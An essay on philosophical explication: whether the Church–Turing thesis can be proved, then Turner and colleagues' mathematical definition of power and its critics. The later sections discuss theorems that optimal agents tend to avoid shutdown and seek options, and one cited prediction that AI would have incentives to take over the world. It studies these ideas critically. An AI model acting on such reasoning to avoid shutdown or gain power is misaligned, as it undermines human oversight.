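There may be more than one way to clarify effective calculability. In *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure*, De Benedetto (2021) distinguishes Turing's notion of what a human computer can do from a notion of algorithms that he traces to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. He argues that clarifying the concept and then defining it are not enough to explain the difference, so he adds a third step. The three steps resemble Smith's three levels for validity.

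Turing's definition meets Carnap's requirements well. It is exact, its machines are simple, and it is the basis for a theory of what programs can and cannot do. But Gödel thought that nobody who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could choose a different concept, whereas Carnap held that, strictly speaking, it made no sense to ask whether a replacement for an informal concept was right.

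Church and Turing used their definitions to prove that no effective method decides validity, which favours Gödel's view, or at least requires much more than Carnap's similarity. Agreement with the informal concept in most cases is enough for a definition of temperature or fish, but not for such a proof. If Turing's definition missed even one effective method, that method might decide validity, and Hilbert and Ackermann's question would still be open.

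## Whether the Church–Turing thesis can be proved

Stephen Kleene, who named Church's thesis, thought that nobody could prove it. In a 1952 textbook, he argued that because effective calculability is a vague, intuitive notion, people can collect evidence that the exact definition never conflicts with it, but can't prove that the two coincide. Szabó (2017), in *Human and Machine Computation*, calls this the classical view and defends it. Turing held a similar view, writing in 1954 of a closely related thesis that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof".

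The logician Elliott Mendelson challenged this view in *Second Thoughts about Church's Thesis and Mathematical Proofs* (1990). He argued that mathematicians accept many other claims that link an informal concept to an exact one, without calling them theses. He also argued that half of Church's thesis already has a proof.

### Continuity as a thesis

Mendelson's examples include the definitions of function, limit and continuity. Murawski (2004) recounts in *Church's thesis and its epistemological status* that mathematicians before the nineteenth century tied a function to a rule for calculating it, usually a formula. Mathematicians now define a function as a set of ordered pairs, so squaring is the set containing (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on.

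Informally, a function is continuous if its graph has no breaks, or if a small change in x makes only a small change in f(x). The exact definition, which goes back to Karl Weierstrass and other nineteenth-century mathematicians, is that f is continuous at a if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

|x − a| < δ implies |f(x) − f(a)| < ε

Here ε is the error someone will tolerate in the output, and δ is an input error small enough to keep the output error within ε. If f(x) = 3x, then δ = ε/3 works everywhere. Suppose instead that a letter of up to 100 grams costs one dollar to post and a heavier one costs two. At 100 grams, no δ works for ε = 0.5, because even the slightest extra weight adds a dollar.

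Mathematicians accepted this definition of continuity without a proof that it fits the informal concept. It gives the right answer in clear cases, and it lets them prove things they already believed, such as that a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another is zero somewhere in between. It also settles cases nobody had a view on. For example, the function that equals 0 at every irrational number and 1/q at every fraction p/q in lowest terms is continuous only at the irrational numbers.

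The definition even separates two ideas that people had treated as one. The first is that a function skips no values, and the second is that small changes in x produce only small changes in f(x). The definition captures the second idea, not the first. For example, let f(x) = sin(1/x) when x is not 0, and let f(0) = 0. Near 0 the graph swings between −1 and 1 infinitely often. It never skips a value between two heights, so in one sense it has no breaks. But moving x a tiny distance from 0 can change f(x) by as much as 1, so the function is not continuous at 0.

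This comparison helps Mendelson less than he wanted. Szabó points out that Mendelson calls the other theses well accepted but never says that anyone has proved them. So the examples show that mathematicians can reasonably rely on such a thesis without a proof, which a defender of the classical view can accept. The philosopher Robert Black went further and claimed that one of them does have a proof, namely the thesis that the second-order Peano axioms capture the structure of the natural numbers. Black argued that the numbers clearly satisfy the axioms and that all models of the axioms have the same structure. Szabó replies that the whole argument depends on the claim that the numbers "clearly" satisfy the axioms.

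### The half that has a proof

Mendelson's other argument is stronger. One can build every recursive function from a few simple ones, such as adding 1, by substituting one function into another, defining each value from the one before, and searching for the smallest number that meets a condition. A person can calculate the simple functions, and can also calculate whatever these operations make from functions they can already calculate, as long as every search eventually succeeds. So every recursive function is effectively calculable. Mendelson called this "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics", even though it uses the informal concept.

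Smith (2007), in *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, his review of a collection of essays with that title, gives another example. The *primitive recursive* functions are those that one can build without the open-ended search. Textbooks prove as a theorem that some effectively calculable functions are not among them. Number the definitions of all the primitive recursive functions of one variable, so that they define f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and let

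d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

Anyone can calculate d(n) by finding definition number n, working out its value at n and adding 1. But d differs from f₀ at 0, from f₁ at 1, and so on, so it is not on the list. (The same trick does not produce a calculable function that is not recursive, because no machine can pick out the definitions whose searches always succeed.)

The philosopher Janet Folina believes the thesis is true but doesn't think it can be proved in the proper sense. She argues that mathematicians normally call something a proof only if they believe that someone could in principle turn it into a formal deduction from axioms. Smith replies that she can reserve the word "proof" for such arguments, and that the important question is whether an argument for the other half of the thesis could be as convincing as the argument about d. He also argues that an imprecise concept can have exactly the same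 extension as a precise one. For example, the phrase "those guys over there" is imprecise, but in the right circumstances it picks out exactly Kurt, Stephen and Alonzo. That seems right, provided it's clear who is in the group.

### Gandy and Sieg: the limits of a person

The harder half of the thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every effectively calculable function. Every attempt to prove this starts with a list of properties that all effective methods are supposed to have, followed by a proof that a Turing machine can compute any function that a method with those properties can.

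Robin Gandy thought that Turing's analysis of the human computer was already a proof, and as rigorous as many that mathematicians accept. The logician Wilfried Sieg stated the conditions more explicitly. He calls a person who calculates by rule a "computor", to avoid confusion with the machine, and imposes three conditions:

- Boundedness: there is a fixed limit on the number of arrangements of symbols that a computor can recognize immediately.
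- Locality: a computor can change only arrangements that they immediately recognize.
- Determinacy: what the computor immediately recognizes fixes the next step.

If the computor works on strings of symbols, a Turing machine can compute anything they can because, as in Turing's argument, a finite table of rules can cover every case. Sieg later replaced the strings with finite sets, whose members may also be finite sets, and so on. This covers calculations with diagrams and other layouts that are not simply rows of symbols.

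The most doubtful condition is boundedness, at least if it has to cover states of mind as well as symbols. Gödel objected in 1972 that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of distinct states might grow without limit during a calculation. Kleene replied that mathematicians can describe an algorithm to one another completely before anyone uses it. Nobody could explain in a finite conversation how to respond to infinitely many states of mind that the listener has not had yet. This is a good answer when applied to following rules. Gödel's point may still hold for mathematical thinking in general, but the thesis is not about that.

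Sieg does not claim to have proved the thesis. He regards his result as a theorem about anything that satisfies his conditions, much as a theorem of group theory is about anything that satisfies the group axioms. Whether people who calculate by rule satisfy his conditions is a separate question.

### Dershowitz and Gurevich: the parts of an algorithm

Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, do claim a proof. They begin with algorithms rather than people and propose four postulates, which are roughly these:

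1. An algorithm moves from state to state in separate steps, and each state determines the next.
2. A state is a structure, meaning a collection of objects with operations on them. Only the structure matters, not what the objects are made of.
3. A fixed, finite description governs all the steps, so no step requires an unlimited search through the state.
4. The initial state contains only operations that are undeniably computable.

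Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple case. The state contains a pair of numbers (a, b), and each step replaces it with b and the remainder when a is divided by b. The method stops when the second number is 0:

(48, 18) → (18, 12) → (12, 6) → (6, 0)

The answer is 6. However large the numbers are, each step uses only the current pair and one remainder.

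Gurevich had already used the first three postulates to describe algorithms in general, including those whose basic operations nobody can carry out. Suppose the initial state contains a function h, where h(n) is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that looks up h(n) in a single step satisfies the first three postulates and solves the halting problem. The fourth postulate excludes this algorithm by restricting which operations the initial state can contain. For numbers, Dershowitz and Gurevich allow basic logic and the operations of school arithmetic, such as addition, multiplication and whole-number division. They prove that every numerical function computed by an algorithm that satisfies all four postulates is recursive.

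The fourth postulate is the weakest, because it is hard to say which operations are undeniably computable without already having a definition of "computable". Szabó finds the list of operations ad hoc. Nobody seriously doubts that people can multiply, so the main danger is that the list is too short. An effective method might use a basic operation that one can't build from those listed, and the theorem would not apply to that method.

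Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, describe a version that needs no list. The initial state may contain only finite data and a standard way of constructing the objects, in which each object has exactly one construction. For instance, repeatedly adding 1 to 0 constructs every whole number. This excludes the function h, because writing it down would take an infinite table, and the postulate doesn't mention computability.

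Sieg found a gap in the proof itself. Dershowitz and Gurevich consider it clear that one can write any of their algorithms in an ordinary programming language, and they describe the missing details as an undergraduate programming assignment. Sieg replied that such an assignment would cover one algorithm, whereas the theorem is about all of them. He compared this with Church's unsupported assumption that every step of an algorithm is recursive. The gap looks repairable, because Gurevich had shown that a finite list of conditional instructions can reproduce any algorithm that satisfies the first three postulates, and a single program could presumably carry out any such list.

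### Kripke: computation as deduction

Saul Kripke published a very different argument in 2013, inspired by a less famous one in Turing's paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in steps that amount to this:

1. A computation is a deduction, because its result follows from the instructions and the input.
2. One can express the steps of any mathematical argument in first-order logic.
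3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever follows in first-order logic has a derivation.
4. A Turing machine can find every derivation.

So a machine can calculate f(m) by listing everything derivable from the instructions until it reaches a statement of the form f(m) = n. For example, it could start from Church's two equations for addition and list their consequences until it reached f(3, 2) = 5. This would be extremely slow, but the thesis sets no limit on how long a calculation may take.

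The last two steps are theorems. The first is plausible but doesn't distinguish computation from much else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, the result of carrying out any instructions follows from them in this way, even if no computer could carry them out. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim about first-order logic. This claim is usually called "Hilbert's thesis", which is misleading because Hilbert considered second-order logic indispensable. The difference between the two logics matters because no machine can list all the valid consequences of a set of second-order axioms, so the argument would fail if people could calculate by some rule that only second-order logic can express.

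The computer scientist Michael Rabin objected that Kripke's argument is circular. Someone who doubts the Church–Turing thesis can imagine a stronger logic and a machine, more powerful than Turing's, that checks its proofs. Kripke replied to such cases that he does not regard a process as a computation if one can't express its steps in first-order logic. This protects his premise but also makes it part of what he means by "computation", and Rabin's doubter may mean something else by it.

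### Smith: squeezing calculability

Smith himself proposes a squeezing argument in his textbook *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems*. Recursiveness is a sufficient condition for being effectively calculable, by the proof that Mendelson admired. For a necessary condition, Smith uses computability by a kind of algorithm that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspensky defined in the 1950s. These algorithms work on a network of linked cells instead of a tape. Each step changes only a limited region, but it can add or remove cells and links. Such algorithms compute only recursive functions, so if every effective method is of this kind, the effectively calculable functions are exactly the recursive ones.

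The network is a more flexible workspace than the tape, so an argument that starts from it can assume less about what calculation must be like. In his review, Smith observes that people often throw away rough work or rearrange the pages of a long calculation, and nothing in the idea of an effective method forbids this. A Turing machine's tape keeps its shape, so we need a theorem to know that the machine can do the same work.

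They still have to accept that every effective method fits the network model, and this is the weakest premise. Dershowitz and Gurevich deny that every algorithm satisfies Kolmogorov's restrictions on states, so they allow structures of any kind. Smith thinks more general models soon move away from the original subject, which was what someone of limited abilities can do in small, definite steps.

### Large judgements and small ones

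All these arguments face an obvious objection. Even if someone proves that only recursive functions satisfy their axioms for computability, they still have to show that the axioms fit the informal concept. Murawski says that this brings back Church's thesis at another level. Szabó likewise objects that Dershowitz and Gurevich's theorem presupposes that every effective method satisfies their postulates, which is a new thesis without a proof.

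The usual reply is that every proof starts from unproved principles. Boker and Dershowitz report the view that agreeing on first principles for computation is as reasonable as agreeing on them for logic or set theory. This is true, but it doesn't explain what anyone gains by replacing one unproved claim with several.

This helps because the smaller claims are easier to test. In the 1920s logicians considered whether the primitive recursive functions might be all the calculable ones. Refuting this directly required a calculable function outside the class, and Wilhelm Ackermann published one in 1928. An argument for the idea, however, would have needed a premise about methods, perhaps that whenever a calculation repeats a step, one can work out beforehand how many repetitions will be enough. It takes little mathematics to see that this premise is wrong, because a person can look for the smallest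 number with some property by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, without knowing how long it will take. This example would have shown that the argument was bad and where to look for an exception to the larger claim, though it would not have refuted that claim.

A failure in Sieg's conditions would be easy to recognize in the same way. Someone who rejects boundedness has to describe a person who can tell infinitely many arrangements apart at a glance, and it is hard to see how such a person would be following ordinary rules. This advantage shrinks as the axioms become more technical, because few people have firm intuitions about sets of sets of symbols.

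The mathematician Harvey Friedman offers a useful standard in *Remarks on Church's Thesis* (2016), where he describes the thesis as a request for a striking result, namely that some notion turns out to be recursive under "unexpectedly weak conditions". He thinks the real discussion begins when people propose proofs and others compare and criticize them. By this standard, the attempted proofs are progress even though none is final. They also have different weak points, so someone who doubts Hilbert's thesis can still be persuaded by an argument from boundedness. But they all rely on the assumption that a method is fixed in advance and proceeds in separate, definite steps, so they would all fail if that assumption were false.

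### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, another member of the Vienna Circle, argued in 1945 that most everyday concepts have what he called open texture, meaning that past use does not settle how they apply in every new case. Suppose a creature that looks and behaves like a cat one day grows to a gigantic size. Our past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether it is still a cat, because nobody had thought of the possibility, and we could reasonably decide either way.

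Stewart Shapiro applied this idea to computability in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture* (2006). On this view, the informal concept of the early 1930s had no definite extension. Church, Turing and others sharpened it as they worked, so there was no fully determinate concept for their definitions to match.

Smith gives an example of a question that ordinary use left open. A common version of Ackermann's function has three rules:

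A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)

A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

The rules for the Ackermann function are easy to follow and always produce an answer eventually, but A(4, 3) has more digits than the observable universe has particles. Everyday examples of calculation don't settle whether a person can calculate this function. Logicians decided that a person can, because they wanted a concept of calculation that ignores limits on time and paper but excludes procedures that require ingenuity.

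In 1959 the Hungarian logician László Kalmár raised a harder case, which can be put roughly in terms of programs. Let t(n) be the number of steps that program n takes before it stops, or 0 if it never stops. No Turing machine computes t, since such a machine would solve the halting problem. But a person could run the program while looking for a proof, by any correct means, that it will never stop. If either attempt succeeds, they know t(n). So if the Church–Turing thesis applies to this procedure, some program runs forever although no correct reasoning can prove that it does. Kalmár found this hard to believe. He did not require the same method to work for every input, and he concluded that the extension of "effectively calculable" would keep changing as mathematics developed.

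Most logicians reply that "any correct means" is not a method, because nobody can write it down in advance as a set of rules. There is some evidence that this requirement was already part of the concept of a method, and not something logicians decided to add. When Heinrich Behmann described the decision problem in 1922, he asked for a completely determined, general set of instructions that would settle any given claim in finitely many steps. That excludes Kalmár's procedure, at least for people working on the decision problem.

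Turing's limits on sight and memory are a less clear case. No one seems to have stated them before 1936, but that doesn't show that people were free to reject them. A speaker can follow a rule of grammar for years without being able to state it, yet recognize it at once when someone else does. Gödel similarly said that logicians had not perceived the concept sharply until Turing gave them the right perspective. Shapiro's account differs from this only if competent people could have understood Turing's reasons and still reasonably chosen differently. That seems true of the decision to ignore limits on time and paper, but it is doubtful for the claim that nobody can distinguish infinitely many symbols at a glance.

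Smith separates the same two steps here as he does for validity, and thinks Shapiro moves too quickly between them. People could have made different choices when they refined the rough idea of what one can compute into the idea of an effective method. But the refined idea, though still informal, may be definite enough to settle whether effective methods and Turing machines compute the same functions.

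If the concept did have open texture, the thesis was partly a proposal about how to use the word "calculable" and partly a claim about what follows from accepting the proposal. Turing described the related thesis about puzzles in just this way, writing that it is a theorem in so far as we already know what a puzzle is and a definition in so far as we don't.

It also follows that one half of the thesis was always more open to proof than the other. Even before 1936, someone could have shown that people can calculate every recursive function, because this holds on any reasonable way of making "calculable" precise, except those that limit time and paper. Nobody could have proved the converse, that every function people can calculate is recursive, without first excluding readings like Kalmár's. Anyone offering a proof at that time would have had to persuade people to accept its premises, and accepting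 them would have made the concept more precise. This is arguably what happened when Turing's paper appeared.

### Two clarifications of one concept

There may also be more than one good way to make the concept definite. De Benedetto uses his distinction between Turing's notion and Kolmogorov's to explain how the two sets of axioms differ. Sieg's axioms explicate what a human computer can do, which he calls "computorability", while Dershowitz and Gurevich's postulates explicate what an algorithm can do, which he calls "algorithmability". De Benedetto's doctoral thesis, *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies* (2022), places Gandy's work under computorability.

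Dershowitz and Gurevich's account agrees with Sieg's about which functions are calculable but not about what counts as a step. An algorithm that satisfies Dershowitz and Gurevich's postulates can multiply two 50-digit numbers in a single step, because multiplication is one of the basic operations. Sieg's computor can't take in 100 digits at a glance and has to work through them a few at a time.

The step De Benedetto adds to explication allows for such intermediate notions, which are sharper than the intuitive concept but not yet formal. On this account, each set of axioms is meant to describe a different notion. We can then ask whether Sieg's axioms describe a person following rules, and whether Dershowitz and Gurevich's postulates describe an algorithm, without assuming that only one can be right.

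Which account is better depends on the purpose. Sieg's explains why someone with pencil and paper can't decide which first-order arguments are valid. Dershowitz and Gurevich's is closer to how programmers describe their work, since programmers rarely break multiplication down into marks on paper. Either account is enough for the Entscheidungsproblem, because no method covered by either one solves it.

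The word "algorithm" now extends well beyond both accounts. Computer scientists apply it to processes that interact with their surroundings or update many parts at once. Boker and Dershowitz report that Gurevich himself believes no definition can capture algorithms in the most general sense. *Means-fit effectivity* (2020) calls effectivity "famously elusive" and proposes a more general notion, partly because the usual one ignores limits on resources, which engineers must take into account. So Kalmár's prediction has come partly true. The concept of an algorithm has kept changing, but the changes have not produced a counterexample to the thesis.

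## Power as the ability to reach many goals

When Turing defined computation, people had been calculating by rule for centuries and could usually agree on whether someone had followed the rules, but people agree much less about power. They say that money is power, that a driver has the power to stop a car, and that a dictator has power over a country. Philosophers often distinguish *power to*, the ability to bring things about, from *power over*, the ability to control or affect other people. The two often go together, but a hermit with a well-stocked cabin can do many things while having hardly any power over other people.

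AI researchers wanted an exact definition of power to assess the prediction that intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, and Bostrom's version is known as the *instrumental convergence* thesis. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, suspected that people with such worries were only projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to clarify the dispute by defining power mathematically and proving when agents seek it. They started from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, so their explicandum was "power to" rather than "power over".

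### Markov decision processes

They worked with a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. A *Markov decision process* has five parts:

- a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the action, whatever happened earlier
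- a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which fixes how much later rewards count

A reward that comes t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. If γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 counts as 0.5 if it comes one step from now and 0.25 if it comes two steps from now. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A policy is optimal if it leads to the highest total of discounted rewards, and this total is the *optimal value* of the state where the agent starts, written V*(s, γ).

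Every action taken in a shutdown state leads back to that state. If its reward is r, an agent that starts there collects r + γr + γ²r + ..., which equals r/(1 − γ).

Turner and colleagues took the reward function out of the model, which leaves a map of where the agent can go. They then asked how well an agent could do from each place under each of many reward functions.

### From average value to POWER

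If a reward function represents a goal, its optimal value measures how well the agent can achieve that goal. One can therefore try to measure the ability to achieve many goals by averaging optimal values over a probability distribution on reward functions. Turner and colleagues considered this measure first and found two faults in it. It counts the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent cannot change, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

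Their corrected measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the present state. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average. POWER is therefore the average reward per future step that an optimal agent can expect before anyone knows its goals.

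Their example has rewards drawn independently and evenly from the numbers between 0 and 1. One such number averages 1/2, the larger of two averages 2/3, and the largest of n averages n/(n + 1). Consider an agent in three different positions:

- Shutdown: it stays where it is forever, so it averages 1/2.
- A free pair: it can stay in either of two states. It goes to the better one and remains there, so it averages 2/3.
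- A restricted pair: it can stay where it is or visit a second state, but it has to come straight back from the second state. On the next step it can have the better of the two, which averages 2/3. On the step after that it is back where it started, whatever it chose, which averages 1/2. This pattern repeats.

The weighted average for the restricted pair is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.5 this is (2/3 + 1/4)/1.5 = 11/18, or about 0.61.

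| Position | Average optimal value, γ = 0.5 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1.00 | 50.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restricted pair | 1.11 | 58.3 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Free pair | 1.17 | 66.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The restricted pair loses POWER as γ rises, because the forced return matters more to an agent that cares about later steps.

### Why shutdown does not score zero

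An agent that has been shut down can't do anything, but it still has a POWER of 1/2, because POWER measures how well the agent's goals turn out, not how much the agent contributes to the outcome. Some reward functions happen to give shutdown a high reward and others a low one, and the average is 1/2.

The zero point of POWER has no special meaning. Adding 10 to every reward would add 10 to the POWER of every state, just as changing from Celsius to kelvins adds the same number to every temperature. Subtracting 1/2 from every score in the example would give shutdown a score of 0 and the free pair 1/6. That would be closer to the informal concept, but it would not affect the theorems, which only compare states with one another.

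A distribution centred on shutdown causes more trouble because it changes how the states rank. Suppose the only possible reward function gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state. Shutdown then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, while the free pair has 0. This is correct in one sense, because an agent that wants only to be shut down could not be better placed. But a prisoner who wants to stay in his cell isn't powerful. The informal idea was about a *range* of goals, and this distribution contains only one.

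The formula doesn't define power until someone chooses a probability distribution over goals, and the informal concept gives little guidance about which to choose. The uniform distribution is a natural choice for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals, but designers don't choose an agent's goals at random.

### More options, more POWER

Turner and colleagues dealt with this by proving results that hold for "most" distributions, in a special sense. Reassigning a distribution's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a family of distributions, which they call an orbit. A state has more POWER than another for most distributions if, in every orbit, the distributions that give it more POWER than the other are at least as numerous as those that give it less.

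Their first main theorem is that states with more options have more POWER in this sense. An option here is a whole course through the map, described by how often the agent visits each state. One state has at least as many options as another if swapping the labels of some states turns all the other state's options into options of the first. (Courses that no reward function makes uniquely best can be ignored.)

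The two pairs illustrate the proof, since the free pair has more options than the restricted pair. Some distributions favour the restricted pair, such as one that gives reward 1 to both of its states and 0 to all others. Swapping the two pairs' rewards turns each of these into a distribution that favours the free pair, and no two become the same one. When rewards are independent and all follow the same distribution, swapping changes nothing, so the orbit has a single member and the state with more options has at least as much POWER under that distribution itself.

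A second theorem applies when two actions lead to separate parts of the map and one part contains a copy of the other. For most distributions, the action that leads to the larger part is at least as likely to be optimal, and it leads to at least as much POWER.

A third result covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. For any given state, including shutdown, most reward functions lead such an agent to end up elsewhere. If an agent can settle in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are random, shutdown is the best state one time in ten. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single game-over screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. So most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

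The theorems based on this definition show that an agent can avoid shutdown without anything like a survival instinct, because most goals are easier to achieve if it keeps running. They also state conditions under which this happens, which the informal argument lacked.

The result isn't true by definition either. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a map on which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions. Similarly, a traveller can reach more places from a central station than from a local bus stop, but the station is a detour for anyone whose destination is on the bus route.

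The theorems apply only to optimal policies on finite maps where the agent always knows its state. Irregular randomness in the environment can also make it hard for one part of a map to contain an exact copy of another. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### A comparison with empowerment

Nobody can check a definition of power against a later outcome, so Turner and colleagues relied partly on judgements about simple cases. They compared POWER with *empowerment*, an older measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can affect what it observes n steps later. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps.

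Empowerment can depend on whether the number of steps, n, is odd or even. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with a room on either side, and must leave the hall on one step and return on the next. After an odd number of steps it can be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it must be in the hall, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore does not converge as n grows. POWER does converge as γ approaches 1, because the hall follows the same formula as the restricted pair, which approaches 7/12.

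Empowerment can also fail to distinguish one choice from two. Suppose an agent has to go to A or B, and then to a final state, C or D. On one map, A leads only to C and B only to D. On another, both A and B lead to both C and D. On both maps, the agent can end up in either of two states however many steps it takes, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. But on the second map it can choose the better of A and B and then, separately, the better of C and D. With random rewards and γ = 0.5, its POWER is about 0.62 on the first map and 0.67 on the second.

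Turner and colleagues accept that one could repair empowerment, for instance by measuring the agent's influence on whole sequences of states. They also give a case that POWER handles badly. Some policy leads you to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. POWER overstates your power here because it is defined for an agent that knows its whole environment.

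To fix this, they replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. Their example has five final states, two of which can be reached only by picking one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, an agent that can find the three easy states scores 3/4, and an agent that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. Under this definition, learning about the world is a way to gain power, which seems right.

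Turing also ignored some human limits. This didn't weaken his result, which was about what people can't do, because a task that is impossible without those limits is also impossible with them. But Turner and colleagues' theorems are about what agents tend to do, and a limited agent might not do what an all-knowing one would.

### What most goals say about one agent

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the theorems predict behaviour, because an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely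 to commit one.

This criticism is correct for the strongest reading of the theorems, which some people held. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner and colleagues are more careful in the original paper, where they note that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers try to choose good reward functions.

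The best reply is that the theorems describe the problem designers face rather than predict what they will produce. If most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown has to find one that doesn't, and cannot expect to do so by accident. How hard this is depends on how training works, which the model does not include.

Thorstad is optimistic about training. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused, citing the right moral reasons. But this mainly shows that the model knew what people would want, and Turner had already argued in his dissertation that an AI might know this and still not act on it.

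### Dreamland

Thorstad also questions the counting of options. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. Once there, the agent can never leave, but it can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With independent, uniformly distributed rewards, a Dreamland of nine states has a POWER of 9/10, compared with 1/2 for ordinary shutdown. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there.

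This leaves two possibilities, neither of which helps the argument that AI is dangerous. Perhaps agents would tend to enter Dreamland, in which case we can make them safe by providing one. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument relied on that number to show that shutdown is unattractive.

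One can reply that two states should count as different options only if the agent might value them differently. If the agent cares only about the world outside Dreamland, every state in Dreamland has the same reward, and the POWER of Dreamland falls back to 1/2. This saves the conclusion about shutdown but requires an assumption about what agents care about, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to need no such assumption.

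Someone can give shutdown as much POWER as they like by describing it as many states instead of one. Turing's analysis has a similar problem with notation, since someone could make a simple machine "solve" the halting problem by choosing a peculiar way to write numbers. Both definitions work if the description is sensible, but people have to use the informal concept to decide which descriptions are sensible.

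### Options that power does not rank

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is worth having. Free birthday candles are worth having too, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligent AI would go to any trouble to get either.

Gallow therefore asked what an agent would choose if its desires were random. In a single decision between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. Among three or more, it is more likely to choose an act whose outcome is more certain. The value of a gamble is an average, so it varies less from one set of desires to another than the value of a definite outcome does. The definite outcome is thus more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one example with three acts, the probabilities of being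 chosen are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

Single decisions are a poor test of instrumental convergence, though, because money and computing power are useful for what an agent does later. In sequences of decisions, Gallow did find a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' theorems, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards power in any natural sense. According to Thorstad, one of Gallow's reasons is that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

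Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replied to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He replaced Markov decision processes with decision trees, a more general setting in which an agent makes a series of choices that lead to an outcome, and can value the outcomes in any way. He proved that power, defined in several ways, is useful for most goals in this setting, but that no such notion of power ranks every pair of options.

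For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent choose between two of them. Option B gives it a 50% chance to choose among four and a 50% chance of getting only one.

| Agent's goals | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Each outcome has a random value from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| One outcome in ten is worth 1, the rest nothing | 0.20 | 0.25 |

On average, option A is better for agents with the first kind of goals and option B for agents with the second kind, although neither kind favours any outcome in advance. So we can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

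Almost everyone would agree that an option gives at least as much power as another if it allows everything the other does. A squeezing argument could start from this clear case, but it would also need a theorem showing that nothing falls between the clear cases, and for power many comparisons do. POWER can rank options like A and B only because someone has already chosen a distribution.

If an option gives the agent absolute power, so that it can bring about any outcome it likes, no other option can be better, whatever the agent's goals are. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which are also the agents people worry about most.

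### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead to the first set, some rearrangement of those settings leads to the second.

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with the ghost, a cherry or an apple, and that the agent's utilities for these are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost gets the 10 in two of the six possible orders and a fruit gets it in the other four, so an agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility survives in twice as many orders as it dies in. In general, if each assignment of utilities that leads to a set of outcomes A has n rearrangements of its own that lead to a set B, then at least n times as many assignments lead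 to B as to A. Turner and Tadepalli apply this to a program that learns by trial and error which of five first moves to make in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where n is 4 because each move has four alternatives.

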